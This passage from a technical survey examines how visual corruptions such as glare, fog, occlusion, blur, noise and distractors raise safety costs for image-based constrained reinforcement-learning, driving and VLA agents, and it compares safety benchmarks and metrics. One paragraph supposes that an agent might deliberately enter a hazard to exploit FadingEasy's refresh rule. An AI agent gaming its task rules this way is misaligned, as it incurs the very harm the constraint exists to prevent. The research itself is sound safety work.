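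CoIRL-AD's result in snow is the most relevant to safety. Its collision rate nearly tripled, although the average distance between its plan and the recorded path rose only from 0.63 m to 0.64 m. Most plans stay the same when there is nothing nearby to hit, and a small sideways error matters only next to another car. Path accuracy therefore can't replace a measure of safety violations.

### Lighting

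A uniform change of brightness multiplies every pixel value x by a factor a and may add an offset b:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(a\,x + b,\,0,\,1)$$

where clip keeps the result between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The cue at risk is the contrast between hazard and floor, which also gets multiplied by a. If they differ by 0.5 and a is 0.2, the difference shrinks to 0.1. An ordinary camera records 256 levels, so a difference of 0.1 still spans about 25 of them, and a network could in principle recover the hazard by rescaling the image. Overexposure is worse. With a = 3, a floor at 0.4 and a hazard at 0.9 both become 1, and no amount of processing can separate them in that frame. Zollicoffer and colleagues' version of glare whitens the whole frame in this way.

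Dimming should cause missed hazards only when the encoder has learned to rely on an absolute colour or brightness. In most measurements, darkening by itself does little harm. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), an unconstrained driving model had a collision rate of 0.14 per cent on clean images and under mild and medium darkening, compared with 0.17 per cent under medium fog. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) tested five corruptions on unconstrained agents that navigate by following written instructions. The standard agent lost between 5.4 and 21.1 per cent of its performance, and low light did the least damage.

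These tests probably understate the effect of a real night. A camera in the dark collects less light, so random variation between pixels becomes larger relative to the scene. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a hazard has a contrast of 0.5 with its background at full brightness. The contrast is five times the noise, but dimming the image by a factor of 0.2 reduces it to 0.1, the same as the noise. Dimming or noise alone would not hide the hazard. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026), which studies vision-language-action (VLA) models, starts from the same observation that a corruption's effect depends on which others are present, so the damage from each can't be added up.

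Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. Light from an object d metres away reaches the camera weakened by a factor of $e^{-\kappa d}$, where κ is the density of the fog, and scattered light replaces what is lost. If κ is 0.1 per metre, an object 5 m away keeps 61 per cent of its contrast and one 20 m away keeps 14 per cent. The agent may therefore see a hazard too late to turn. Synthetic fog that treats near and far pixels alike does not reproduce this delay.

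Reducing a driving model's path error in poor light doesn't guarantee fewer collisions. In *RoCA* (2025), retraining the driving model SparseDrive-S on labelled low-light images reduced its average path error from 0.577 m to 0.547 m but increased its collision rate from 0.145 to 0.228 per cent.

### Texture

A texture change cannot be written as a simple formula applied to the image, because it happens in the scene before the camera records it. A renderer computes each pixel from shape, surface material and light, and a texture change alters the material. Shape, position and overall brightness can all stay the same, but the hazard loses the colour or pattern that the encoder has learned to recognise it by.

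A hypothetical encoder computes a score of blue minus red and treats anything above 0.4 as a hazard. A Safety Gym hazard with a red value of 0.1 and a blue value of 0.9 scores 0.8, and a grey floor scores 0. Dimming the scene to 40 per cent of its original brightness lowers the hazard's score to 0.32, so the encoder misses the hazard unless the image is brightened again. Painting the hazard orange, by swapping its red and blue values, lowers its score to −0.8, and brightening the image then moves the score further below the threshold.

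With such an encoder, the agent is likely to miss the orange hazard or mistake it for something harmless. If someone lays a blue carpet, the same encoder produces a false hazard wherever the robot looks. Chromatic aberration, a lens fault that shifts the colour channels slightly relative to one another, could have a similar but weaker effect by putting coloured fringes around harmless objects.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark for VLA models, lists "illumination or texture change obscures hazard" as one of its 13 safety categories, so it treats this as a distinct route to unsafe behaviour. Fang and colleagues' corruptions don't include changed surfaces. The claim that repainting a hazard raises a constrained agent's cost in Safety Gym is still an inference.

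### Occlusion

An occlusion replaces part of the image. With a mask m that is 1 where the view is clear and 0 where something blocks it, the camera records

$$x' = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot o$$

where o is the appearance of whatever is in the way and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Values of m between 0 and 1 give a translucent smear. *PriorEye* (2026) tests a driving planner with synthetic dirt on the lens made in this way, and adds handprints by brightening the pixels underneath them, which can overexpose the image as glare does.

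When something blocks the camera's view of a hazard, the robot will probably miss it, and how long it does so depends on what is in the way. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) distinguishes objects in the scene that block each other from faults in the camera, such as dead pixels and lens contaminants. If a pillar hides a hazard, the robot usually uncovers it by moving. Dirt on the lens moves with the robot, and a smear in the middle is most likely to hide hazards straight ahead. A hazard in the robot's direct path stays at the same place in the image as it gets bigger, so the smear can cover it until it outgrows the smear. An off-centre hazard drifts towards the edge of the image as the robot approaches, and is more likely to come into view.

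*Bridging Past and Future* (2025) removed camera views from an unconstrained driving model on nuScenes. The collision rate was 0.09 per cent with all views, 0.22 per cent with only the front view, and 1.83 per cent with blank images. Losing the side and rear views increased the average path error by only 15 per cent, from 0.59 m to 0.68 m, but more than doubled the collision rate. A car coming up alongside has little effect on most of the path but matters a great deal during a lane change.

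Constrained agents can learn to be careful when their view is blocked. Safe SLAC stayed within its cost budget on the box-pushing task, but the box had blocked its camera throughout training. An agent whose camera is first smeared after training has had no chance to learn that caution from a cost signal.

### Blur and noise

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This is a convolution with a kernel k whose weights add up to 1:

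$$x'(u) = \sum_{v} k(v)\,x(u-v)$$

Blur averages each pixel with its neighbors, over a roughly round area when the lens is out of focus and along the direction of travel when the blur comes from motion. Fine detail disappears first. Horizontal motion blur 12 pixels long leaves a 4-pixel-wide hazard with at most a third of its contrast, because each average includes at least 8 pixels of floor. A 20-pixel-wide hazard keeps its full contrast in the middle and loses only its sharp edges. The agent is therefore likely to miss small or distant hazards and to misjudge the edges of large ones.

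A strong Gaussian blur removes fine detail but preserves the overall structure of an image. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) relies on this property in experiments on vision-language models, which answer questions and don't control anything. The same property could be a problem for a robot, because the layout of the arena would remain clear enough to keep driving while a small circle on the floor would disappear.

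In *RoCA*, the unadapted SparseDrive-S had a collision rate of 0.369 per cent under motion blur, about two and a half times its rate in low light. Motion blur also depends on how the robot moves. A sharp turn to avoid one hazard blurs the image just when the robot needs to look for the next, and a policy trained on blur-free simulated frames could not have learned to turn more slowly to reduce blur.

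Sensor noise adds an independent random value to each pixel:

$$x' = x + n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Averaging over N pixels reduces the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With σ = 0.3, the error in the average is about 0.04 for a patch of 64 pixels and 0.15 for a patch of 4. A contrast of 0.5 should remain detectable in both, and a person would have little trouble seeing the larger patch. But an encoder trained on clean images may depend on differences between neighbouring pixels, which the noise obscures. It can then miss a hazard, or detect one that isn't there if random specks match a pattern it learned.

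Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023) explain in *VIBR* why control is particularly vulnerable to visual disturbances. An image classifier can ignore exact positions and textures, but a small visual change may require a controller to act very differently. The controller therefore has to stay sensitive to fine detail, which also makes it sensitive to noise. In *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN*, speckle noise hurt the navigation agents most. UniAD's collision rate more than tripled under Gaussian noise but hardly changed with brightness.

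The severity of noise can be hard to judge automatically. *DRIVE-C* (2026) contains driving footage with 12 corruptions at graded severities, and its baseline model outputs a score that should fall as the image gets worse. The correlation between that score and the correct score was 0.77 for underexposure and 0.73 for motion blur, but only 0.12 for defocus blur and −0.16 for sensor noise. An automatic monitor could therefore miss some of the corruptions that harm driving most.

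### Irrelevant objects

If a visual distractor, such as a moving background or a passing person, leaves the hazard's pixels unchanged, the agent loses no information about the hazard. Dupuis and colleagues assume that every observation uniquely determines the true state. Under that assumption, some function of the image gives the same output for a given state regardless of the background, and an agent that learns this function can ignore the distractor. Occlusion and overexposure break the assumption because a frame with a hidden hazard can be identical to a frame without one, and the agent can't learn to tell identical frames apart.

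A distractor video that covers half of a 4,096-pixel frame accounts for 2,048 of the pixels in the image loss, so an encoder trained with such videos may leave out small hazards, which cover far fewer pixels. If the videos appear only after training, the encoder has to process unfamiliar shapes and colours, and it may represent a blue ball as a hazard.

Dupuis and colleagues tested their method on the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with added visual distractions. The method outperformed other methods in the hardest setting, where the distractions keep changing. The agents had no safety limit and the tasks have no cost signal, so the results cover only reward and don't show whether distractors make a constrained agent miss hazards, stall in front of false ones, or merely drive less efficiently.

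### How an error outlasts the frame

A single bad frame need not matter much, since the robot gets another a moment later. But the agents that use world models also carry information forward. In DreamerV3, which Zollicoffer and colleagues tested and on which SafeDreamer builds, the update has two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ depends on the previous latent state $z_{t-1}$ and action, and the new latent state $z_t$ depends on the memory and the new image. An error in $z_{t-1}$ therefore enters $h_t$ and affects $z_t$, even if the new image is uncorrupted.

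A toy version shows when this does harm. Let $b_t$ be the strength, between 0 and 1, with which the latent state represents a particular hazard, and let each new image count for half:

$$b_t = 0.5\,b_{t-1} + 0.5\,e_t$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the image appears to show the hazard and 0 if it appears to show clear floor. Three frames of glare take b from 1 to 0.125. If the hazard is still in view when the glare ends, two clean frames bring b back to 0.78. But suppose the robot has turned away in the meantime. Images of another part of the arena contain no evidence about this hazard, so b stays at 0.125, and when the robot reverses it drives into a hazard that it had seen clearly a second earlier. The same thing happens to false hazards: a reflection that the robot glimpsed once can keep it away from an empty patch of floor.

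Memory can also help. If the robot saw the hazard clearly before the smear or glare, a world model can keep estimating the hazard's position for a while from the robot's actions alone. These estimates get worse with time, and Zollicoffer and colleagues note that a model running on its own predictions drifts from the true state. They also found that scores on three simulated driving tasks fell almost steadily as camera lag increased, which they attribute to the loss of temporal coherence. Increasing the share of corrupted frames generally did more damage than making the corruption stronger.

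Even without memory, some policies carry an error across several steps. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that many VLA models output a sequence of future actions from a single observation. If the robot carries out ten actions before its next observation, one corrupted frame controls all ten steps, and if those steps cross a hazard, they can incur a total cost of up to 10. The paper lists the effect of a single perception failure on a long series of actions among the main differences between VLA safety and the safety of text-only models.

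Tests on recorded drives miss most of this, because each new frame shows the road as if the car had driven correctly. Fang and colleagues also ran UniAD in a simulator where the car follows its own plans. In one case, the car, given corrupted images, sideswiped a vehicle that cut in, while a version that adapted to the corruption finished the route without a collision. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows a perception error leading to a collision.

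### From miss rate to cost

The following numbers are invented, to show how a modest loss of accuracy can break a constraint. A robot meets ten hazards per episode. It misses 20 per cent of them, and each one it misses costs 10 steps. Its expected cost is

$$10 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 20$$

which is within a budget of 25. Blur then doubles the miss rate to 40 per cent, and the expected cost doubles to 40. The robot still avoids most of the hazards it meets, but it exceeds its budget by 60 per cent. The constraint fails as soon as the miss rate passes 25 per cent.

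Episodes also vary around the average. If misses are independent, the robot exceeds 25 in about 32 per cent of clean episodes and 83 per cent of blurred ones. In practice, misses would probably come in runs, because a smear or a false memory affects several encounters in a row. The worst episodes would then be worse, even if the average stayed the same.

Real agents may start with a smaller safety margin than this one. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained three constrained methods on 64-by-64-pixel images. It found the cost limit harder to satisfy from images than from direct measurements of the state, especially when the view was from outside the robot. The constrained methods gave up reward but still did not reliably stay within the limit. These results came from uncorrupted images.

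The Lagrange multiplier λ does not correct the rise from 20 to 40. It normally stays fixed after training, and even an adjustable multiplier would only scale the critic's cost prediction, which is too low when blur removes a hazard from the latent state. Suppose λ is 0.5. When the latent state contains the hazard, the critic predicts a cost of 10 for crossing it, and the penalty is 5. When blur has removed the hazard, the critic predicts perhaps 0.1, and the penalty is 0.05. Restoring a penalty of 5 would require a λ of 50, which would raise the penalty for a hazard the robot does see to 500. The robot would take enormous detours around visible and false hazards, but would be only slightly more careful on floor that looks empty.

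Further training on blurred images could lower the cost, because λ would rise and the policy would adapt. In Safe SLAC and similar agents, where λ doesn't train the encoder directly, much of the improvement might come from general caution. If the robot took longer routes and met six hazards instead of ten, its expected cost would be 24 at the same 40 per cent miss rate. It would be back within budget but no better at seeing hazards, and it would earn less reward.

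Even during training, the correction comes late. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), on simulated racing, points out that the simulator reports a cost only once a collision has begun, and that λ grows only after an episode has exceeded its cost budget. It proposes using a pretrained vision-language model to recognise danger in the image before contact, but the model could miss the same hazard if it receives images from the same blurred camera.

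Fang and colleagues' adaptation method adjusts a driving model after training, without a cost signal. It changes a small fraction of the network's weights to make its perception more confident and the car's predicted motion match its observed motion more closely. Across the six models, this removed an average of 30 per cent of the increase in collisions caused by noise. Matching the motion alone worked less well. In UniAD, with the method's safeguards against unstable updates, it recovered 20 per cent of the lost path accuracy, but the collision rate rose slightly, from 0.95 to 0.99 per cent.

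## Benchmarks that test constraint satisfaction from images

The collision rates reported for driving models come from systems without a cost budget. To measure how altered images affect safety in a constrained agent, an experimenter needs a simulator that gives the agent only images, computes cost from the true state, and can alter the images after training without changing the task. Distracting Safety Gymnasium provides both costs and controlled changes in appearance, whereas most benchmarks for vision-based safe reinforcement learning lack the changes in appearance and the Distracting Control Suite lacks costs.

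### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of this work began with Safety Gym, which has three robots and three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Its scenes consist of basic geometric shapes, and costs come from hazards and other obstacles. Test episodes normally differ from training episodes only in layout.

Ji and colleagues considered these visuals too simple and gave Safety-Gymnasium more realistic ones. The agent can receive colour images with or without a distance value for each pixel. Across the suite, a robot incurs cost by entering a hazard, hitting a pillar, or touching or displacing a fragile vase, and some tasks add moving objects called gremlins.

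Safety-Gymnasium groups its newer scenes in a family named Safe Vision, which has seven tasks: BuildingGoal, BuildingButton and BuildingPush, which place the older Goal, Button and Push tasks in more detailed surroundings, and the later FadingEasy, FadingHard, Race and FormulaOne. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* page, adding "Vision" to the name of any task in this family or the older navigation family switches the agent's input from numerical measurements to images. Image-based results on Safety-Gymnasium can therefore come from the plain arena with coloured circles. For example, Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1, none of which belongs to Safe Vision.

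Baseline costs for the building tasks are hard to find. Ji and colleagues' main comparison of algorithms covers 54 environments, all navigation or velocity tasks. Detailed scenery may make hazards harder to learn, but it doesn't test an agent on unfamiliar images if the agent has trained in that scenery.

FadingEasy is unusual because objects disappear from view while they still matter. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *FadingEasy* page, the goal fades to full transparency over 150 steps and reappears when the robot reaches it. At level 2, the ten hazards also fade, and they reappear only when the robot incurs a cost. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that never incurs a cost can see the hazards only during the first 150 steps, as they grow fainter. After that it has to rely on memory, much as it would if a smear on the lens hid them.

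Under the refresh rule, entering a hazard makes the hazards visible again, so an agent with a cost budget of 25 might learn to enter one deliberately, accepting some cost to see where they are. This possibility is inferred from the rules and is not a reported behaviour. Comparing levels 1 and 2 does not isolate the effect of having to remember hazards. Only the goal fades at level 1, while the hazards also fade at level 2, but level 2 has two more hazards, a larger arena and ten vases that incur cost, whereas level 1's single vase does not. Any of these differences could affect the cost. The fading is present during training rather than introduced afterwards.

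### HASARD

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on ViZDoom, a research platform that runs the engine of the shooting game Doom. The agent sees a first-person colour image of 160 by 120 pixels, with a 90-degree field of view. An episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of game time. The game's status display at the bottom of the image includes the agent's health, so an agent that loses health in a fall can see the number drop. A Safety Gym robot, by contrast, cannot sense that it is inside an unseen hazard.

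What incurs cost depends on the task:

| Task | Objective | Source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Carry weapons to the starting zone | Exceeding the carrying capacity |
| Remedy Rush | Collect health items | Picking up harmful items |
| Collateral Damage | Hit distant enemies with rockets | Harming neutral units |
| Volcanic Venture | Jump between platforms to collect items | Standing on lava |
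| Precipice Plunge | Descend a cave | Damage from falls |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Blow up barrels | Harming neutral units or itself |

Remedy Rush probably depends most directly on recognising hazards, since an agent has to tell harmful items from healing ones before it reaches them. Collateral Damage also requires the agent to predict where neutral units will be when the rocket lands, so an agent that recognises every unit correctly can still incur cost.

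Each task has three levels. At level 1 of Armament Burden, the agent can see the whole map, and the delivery zone is a distinctive blue. Level 2 adds obstacles that block the view, raised ground that the agent must jump onto, and floor and wall textures that make the weapons harder to pick out. Level 3 adds decoy items, which weigh the agent down but give no reward, and acid pits, which carry a high cost.

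Tomilin and colleagues trained six methods on every task and level, with five random seeds and 500 million steps per run. PPO ignores cost. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward, the fixed-penalty approach that Ray and colleagues criticised. PPOLag adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, and PPOPID adds the control terms that Stooke and colleagues proposed to damp its oscillations. PPOSauté adds safety information to the agent's input, and P3O builds the constraint into a modified PPO objective. The table gives their results on Armament Burden, where the cost budget is 50. Each number averages the last ten data points of the five runs.

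| Method | Reward, level 1 | Cost, level 1 | Reward, level 2 | Cost, level 2 | Reward, level 3 | Cost, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.68 | 109.30 | 4.24 | 99.59 | 1.99 | 118.22 |
| PPOCost | 5.47 | 3.67 | 7.59 | 6.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PPOLag | 7.51 | 52.41 | 4.50 | 53.50 | 2.03 | 31.89 |
| PPOSauté | 2.33 | 32.87 | 1.55 | 30.47 | 2.32 | 37.68 |
| PPOPID | 8.99 | 49.79 | 5.50 | 50.30 | 2.78 | 33.89 |
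| P3O | 8.60 | 40.72 | 5.33 | 39.82 | 2.61 | 29.94 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that PPOPID consistently meets the constraints, although its average cost at level 2 is slightly over the limit of 50. At that level, PPOCost earned more reward than unconstrained PPO and incurred about a sixteenth of the cost, probably because an overloaded agent moves slowly, so avoiding cost also helps with the task. At level 3, PPOCost earned almost no reward.

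The three levels progress from plain surfaces to decoys, but they measure how difficult a task is to learn, not how well an agent copes with images that change after training. The agents scored at level 3 also trained at level 3, with 500 million steps to get used to the textures and decoys. PPOPID's cost fell from 49.79 at level 1 to 33.89 at level 3, but this isn't evidence that decoys improve hazard perception. The fall in reward also has several possible causes, because the higher levels add obstacles, jumps and acid pits along with the visual changes.

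Training on earlier levels can also help an agent on a later one. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID for 100 million steps on each level of Remedy Rush in turn and compared it with an agent that spent all 300 million on level 3. On level 3, the first agent earned a reward of 18.82 and the second earned 6.65. Both stayed under the cost budget of 5, with costs of 4.90 and 3.89 respectively. Other experiments gave agents segmented images or depth readings, also during training.

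HASARD could still support a robustness test. An experimenter could train an agent at level 1, freeze its policy, and then test it at level 1 with level 2's wall and floor textures but not its obstacles. A rise in safety cost would then come from the change in textures.

### Safety-CHORES

Safety-CHORES tests constraint satisfaction in simulated homes. It accompanies SafeVLA, a vision-language-action model trained with a cost constraint. The robot receives camera images and an instruction to find, pick up or fetch an object, and it incurs cost for unsafe events along the way, such as disturbing fragile things. Rooms, furniture and objects vary from home to home.

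Homes held out from training can test whether the robot avoids unfamiliar-looking hazards in unfamiliar rooms, which HASARD's levels cannot. But a new home changes the layout as well as the image, so a higher cost there might come from poor recognition or from a narrower corridor. Changing the lighting in the same home, without moving the furniture, would separate the two causes.

### The Distracting Control Suite

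Controlled visual tests of this kind have existed for longer for agents without safety limits. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds visual disturbances to six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies walk, balance a pole or catch a ball in a cup. The physics and the reward stay the same, and the tasks have no cost signal for safety violations.

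The suite can change the background, the colours of all objects, and the position of the camera, separately or together. A background video is a visual distractor in the strict sense, while recolouring the body that the agent controls is an appearance shift. Moving the camera changes the geometry of the view and fits neither category. Each change can be static, which fixes it for an episode, or dynamic, which lets it vary smoothly from frame to frame. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the strength. For a colour value x, the rule is

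$$x_0\sim\mathcal{U}(x-\beta,\;x+\beta),\qquad x_n=x_{n-1}+\mathcal{N}(0,\;0.03\,\beta)$$

where the first part draws the colour at the start of the episode and the second, used only in the dynamic setting, makes it drift. The colour never moves further than β from the original.

Stone and colleagues first trained agents on clean images and tested them on altered ones. The best methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6 and at a camera strength of only 0.2, which lets the camera swing by up to 18 degrees. Unfamiliar backgrounds did the most damage. Blending a video into the normal background at less than a tenth of full weight halved the score. Static and dynamic changes had similar effects.

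Next, they trained agents with the distractions on. This helped a lot with backgrounds, somewhat with camera position and hardly at all with colour. They held back 30 videos to test whether the benefit carried over to new backgrounds. As the number of training videos grew, scores on the held-back videos improved and then levelled off, while scores on the training videos fell. An agent that does well on its training videos may therefore still do badly on new ones.

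Their best-known result concerns combinations. Suppose an agent keeps a share $s_{\text{cam}}$ of its clean score when only the camera moves, and shares $s_{\text{col}}$ and $s_{\text{bg}}$ with only the colours or the background changed. If the effects were independent, all three together would leave it with

$$s_{\text{cam}}\times s_{\text{col}}\times s_{\text{bg}}$$

At medium strength in the dynamic setting, QT-Opt with random cropping kept 0.52, 0.91 and 0.83 of its clean score under the three distractions separately. The product of these shares is 0.39, but the agent kept only 0.13 when the distractions were combined. The combined score was below the product in all 16 comparisons, covering four methods, two strengths and both settings, though the gap was sometimes small (0.22 against 0.24 in one case).

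These agents had trained with the distractions, so the result partly reflects how hard it is to learn with several of them present. The result also covers only reward. If cost behaves similarly, a constrained agent that stays within its cost budget under dim light alone and under a moving background alone could still exceed it when both occur. This is an inference, and cost need not follow reward, because an agent that stops moving when distracted may incur very little cost.

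Scores on clean images also poorly predicted scores on distracted ones. With the same random cropping, the reinforcement-learning algorithms SAC and QT-Opt averaged 836 and 820 on clean images, but 182 and 317 with mild static distractions. Robustness also varies by task. *MaDi* (2023), which presents an agent that learns to mask distracting pixels, compares seven methods on the suite at a distraction strength of 0.1. One method, SVEA, averaged 871 on the walker task but 105 on the ball-catching task. Testing constrained agents on a single task could therefore easily give a misleading picture of their robustness.

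### Distracting Safety Gymnasium

Lesy, Troch and colleagues created Distracting Safety Gymnasium, which combines these visual changes with safety costs and builds on earlier safety and distraction benchmarks. They use it to evaluate SAIR, an agent designed to ignore distractors but keep safety information. The agent learns from pixels in Safety-Gymnasium's scenes of goals, hazards and vases. Changing a hazard's appearance does not change the cost of entering it.

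Colours can be static, changing only at the start of each episode, or dynamic, changing at every time step. The experimenter sets how fast and how far they change. The background can be a still image or a video, and users can supply their own. The experimenter can also choose which objects change colour, which is the most useful option for studying safety. In Lesy and colleagues' example, the goal, hazards and vases all change dynamically.

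This choice lets an experimenter trace a rise in cost to its source. They could test one fixed policy on one fixed set of layouts under four conditions: normal colours, a recoloured goal, recoloured hazards, and a new background with the objects unchanged. If cost rises only when the hazards change, the agent has probably relied on their colour. If cost rises when only the background changes, the error must come from how the encoder processes the rest of the image, because the hazards' pixels are the same as before. Changing everything at once, as in Lesy and colleagues' example, is a harder test but doesn't show which change raised the cost.

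Very strong recolouring can also make it impossible to tell the goal from the hazards by colour. Suppose the benchmark shifts colours by Stone and colleagues' rule, and the goal is pure green and the hazards pure blue, so their green values are 1 and 0. With β below 0.5, the goal always stays greener than the hazards, so colour still distinguishes them. Above 0.5, a hazard can end up greener than the goal. The agent would then have to rely on shape, which is hard to see in a distant object in a small image. Some of the resulting cost would be unavoidable for any agent, so a robustness test should state the strength of the colour change and check that the objects remain distinguishable.

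The experimenter decides whether test images differ from training images. An agent trained and tested on the same moving videos has learned a harder task, like an agent at level 3 of HASARD. An agent trained on clean images and tested with videos faces an unforeseen change. An agent trained on some videos and tested on others falls between these two cases, and Stone and colleagues' results suggest that its performance will too. Lesy and colleagues report that SAIR outperforms existing safe methods under dynamic distractions. They have released the benchmark's code and SAIR's trained weights and evaluation scripts, but not SAIR's source code. Other researchers can therefore test the trained agent with colours and backgrounds of their own choosing, which is the test most relevant to deployment.

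### Reward, cost and violation frequency

Dividing reward by cost can produce a misleading number, even when a benchmark varies the right things. Ji and colleagues used such a ratio to summarise ten tasks when they compared their library of safe algorithms with other implementations. They expressed reward as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's and cost as a multiple of the cost limit, so a cost above 1 breaks the constraint. For TRPO-Lag, a Lagrangian method, the ratio was 0.51 with their implementation and 0.46 with a rival one.

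Ji and colleagues' version had the better ratio because it earned more reward, but it exceeded the limit on five of the ten tasks, with an average cost of 1.02. The rival version exceeded the limit on two, with an average cost of 0.82. Someone whose first concern was the constraint would probably have chosen the rival version.

A reward-to-cost ratio is just as ambiguous after a visual change. For example, an agent with a cost budget of 25 might have a reward of 20 and a cost of 20 on clean images. In fog, its ratio could drop from 1 to 0.5 because it drives slowly and its reward falls to 10, which leaves it within budget. The ratio could also drop to 0.5 because the agent stops seeing hazards and its cost rises to 40, which is a safety failure.

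Agents that do almost nothing can get a high ratio of reward to cost. On Armament Burden's third level, PPOCost had a reward of 0.04 and a cost of 0.05, a ratio of 0.8. PPOPID had a reward of 2.78 and a cost of 33.89, a ratio of 0.08. PPOCost's ratio was about ten times higher although it delivered almost no weapons, while PPOPID did far more of the task and both agents stayed within budget.

An agent that stands still also looks good when judged by cost alone, but low reward doesn't guarantee low cost. In Ji and colleagues' results for DoggoGoal1, a goal task with a four-legged robot, three constrained methods had a normalised reward of 0.00. Two of them had a cost of 0.00, while the third used 90 per cent of its cost budget.

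Stone and colleagues included a control that could help identify such agents. They trained "blind" agents with the camera facing backwards, away from everything relevant. With dynamic distractions at medium strength, the ordinary agents barely outscored the blind ones. A safety benchmark could include the same control and report the blind agent's cost. If an agent in fog has no more reward and no more cost than a blind one, it may be keeping to its budget through general caution rather than by seeing the hazards.

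When cost depends on severity, as in HASARD, where longer falls cost more, violation frequency adds information that the total cost leaves out. In Safety-Gymnasium's standard tasks, as in Safety Gym, each step inside a hazard costs 1 by default, however deep the robot is, so the total cost already counts those steps. Suppose instead that the cost of a step equals the robot's depth inside the rim in centimetres, and that the hazard has a radius of 20 cm and the robot moves 2 cm per step. Driving through the middle takes 20 steps at an average depth of about 10 cm, for a total cost of about 200. Skimming 2 cm inside the rim for ten steps costs 20, so ten skims cost as much as one crossing but involve 100 steps of violation instead of 20. Blurred edges would tend to cause skims and a hidden hazard would tend to cause a crossing, so the frequency gives a clue to what went wrong.

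The share of episodes that exceed the budget is worth reporting too. With $C_i$ for the total cost of episode i, N for the number of episodes and d for the budget, it is

$$V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\,[\,C_i>d\,]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for an episode over budget and 0 otherwise. The formal constraint limits only the average, and methods differ in how far episodes stray from it. Ji and colleagues found that during training PPO-Lag had more strongly unsafe outcomes than CPO, another constrained method, and also more strongly safe ones. For some uses even one violation is too many, and HASARD has hard-constraint versions in which any violation has immediate consequences.

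All of these costs should be reported with the budget used in training. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag on the same task with budgets of 25, 50 and 75, its cost followed the budget. An agent might therefore have the lowest cost in fog because it was trained with a stricter budget, not because it perceives better. A given rise in cost is also more serious when the budget is small. An extra cost of 5 is a tenth of the budget on Armament Burden and the entire budget on Remedy Rush.

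## Whether hazard perception degrades faster than goal perception

Hazard perception degrades faster than goal perception if, as images get worse, the agent's latent state loses the presence and position of hazards before it loses those of goals. This is different from the agent breaking its constraint before it fails at its task. Cost and task success can test the claim about behaviour, but they are weak evidence about perception, because an agent's actions depend on more than what its latent state contains. If a constrained agent moves from clean images to altered ones, still reaches most of its goals, and exceeds its cost budget, its latent state may still contain the hazards.

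Losing hazard perception faster than goal perception does not always make an agent violate its safety constraint before it starts missing goals. An agent that can no longer detect any hazards incurs no extra cost if unfamiliar images make it stop, or if its routes happen to miss the hazards. The agent can also violate the constraint first when it loses hazards and goals at the same rate, because it usually gets more chances to find a goal than to avoid a hazard.

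Policies can also complete tasks unsafely on ordinary images. In *SafeStage* (2026), a test of four robot-manipulation policies, 23.90 per cent of all runs completed the task while violating a safety requirement. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a small experiment in which safety changed but task success did not. A real robot with a lidar-based safety shield succeeded in 61.1 per cent of 18 episodes and had no collisions. With the shield switched off, it had the same success rate but a collision rate of 27.8 per cent. When the robot's position tracker drifted, however, the robot lost track of its task but kept avoiding obstacles. This robot had separate inputs for hazards and for the task, whereas a camera-only agent has to get both from the same image.

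### Three looks or twenty

Let p be the chance that the agent misses an object in a single frame, and let p be the same for hazards and goals, so that the perception claim is false by construction. If misses are independent and the agent needs to see the object at least once in n frames, it fails with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = p^{\,n}$$

A robot driving towards a hazard might have 3 frames in which to detect it before it is too late to turn, but 20 frames in which to find the goal. Suppose the robot misses an object in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames. At p = 0.2, it misses 0.8 per cent of hazards. At p = 0.6, it misses 21.6 per cent of hazards but fewer than 0.01 per cent of goals. It would miss 21.6 per cent of goals only if p reached about 0.93.

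With ten hazards per episode and a cost of 10 for each one missed, the expected cost rises 27-fold, from 0.8 to 21.6, but stays within a budget of 25. With twelve hazards, the expected cost would be 25.9, and the robot would violate its constraint while still reaching almost every goal.

The result depends heavily on misses being independent across frames. Suppose instead that half of all episodes take place in darkness that hides everything, and that the other half have a miss rate of 0.2. The average miss rate per frame is again 0.6, but the robot now misses 50.4 per cent of hazards and 50 per cent of goals, because looking twenty times doesn't help when the whole episode is dark.

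The repeated-look argument therefore applies best to short disturbances. Five frames of glare can cover the whole approach to a hazard and still leave 15 frames for finding the goal. A repainted hazard looks unfamiliar in every frame, and an encoder that fails to recognise it once will probably fail again, although a closer view or a different angle may help. The argument therefore gives much less reason to expect constraints to fail first under new colours or lighting, the changes researchers have tested in constrained VLA models.

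### Reasons to expect hazards to fade first, and reasons not to

Small hazards add little to the image loss and cost labels are rare, so the learned latent state may represent hazards less well than goals. Errors in locating hazards also matter more. In TurtleBot-Nav, one of the simulated tasks described below, the robot reaches its goal when it comes within 0.5 m of it, so a 0.3 m error in the goal's estimated position barely matters, and the robot can correct it as it gets closer. The same error in the estimated position of an obstacle's edge can put the robot inside the obstacle, incurring cost before a closer view reveals the mistake.

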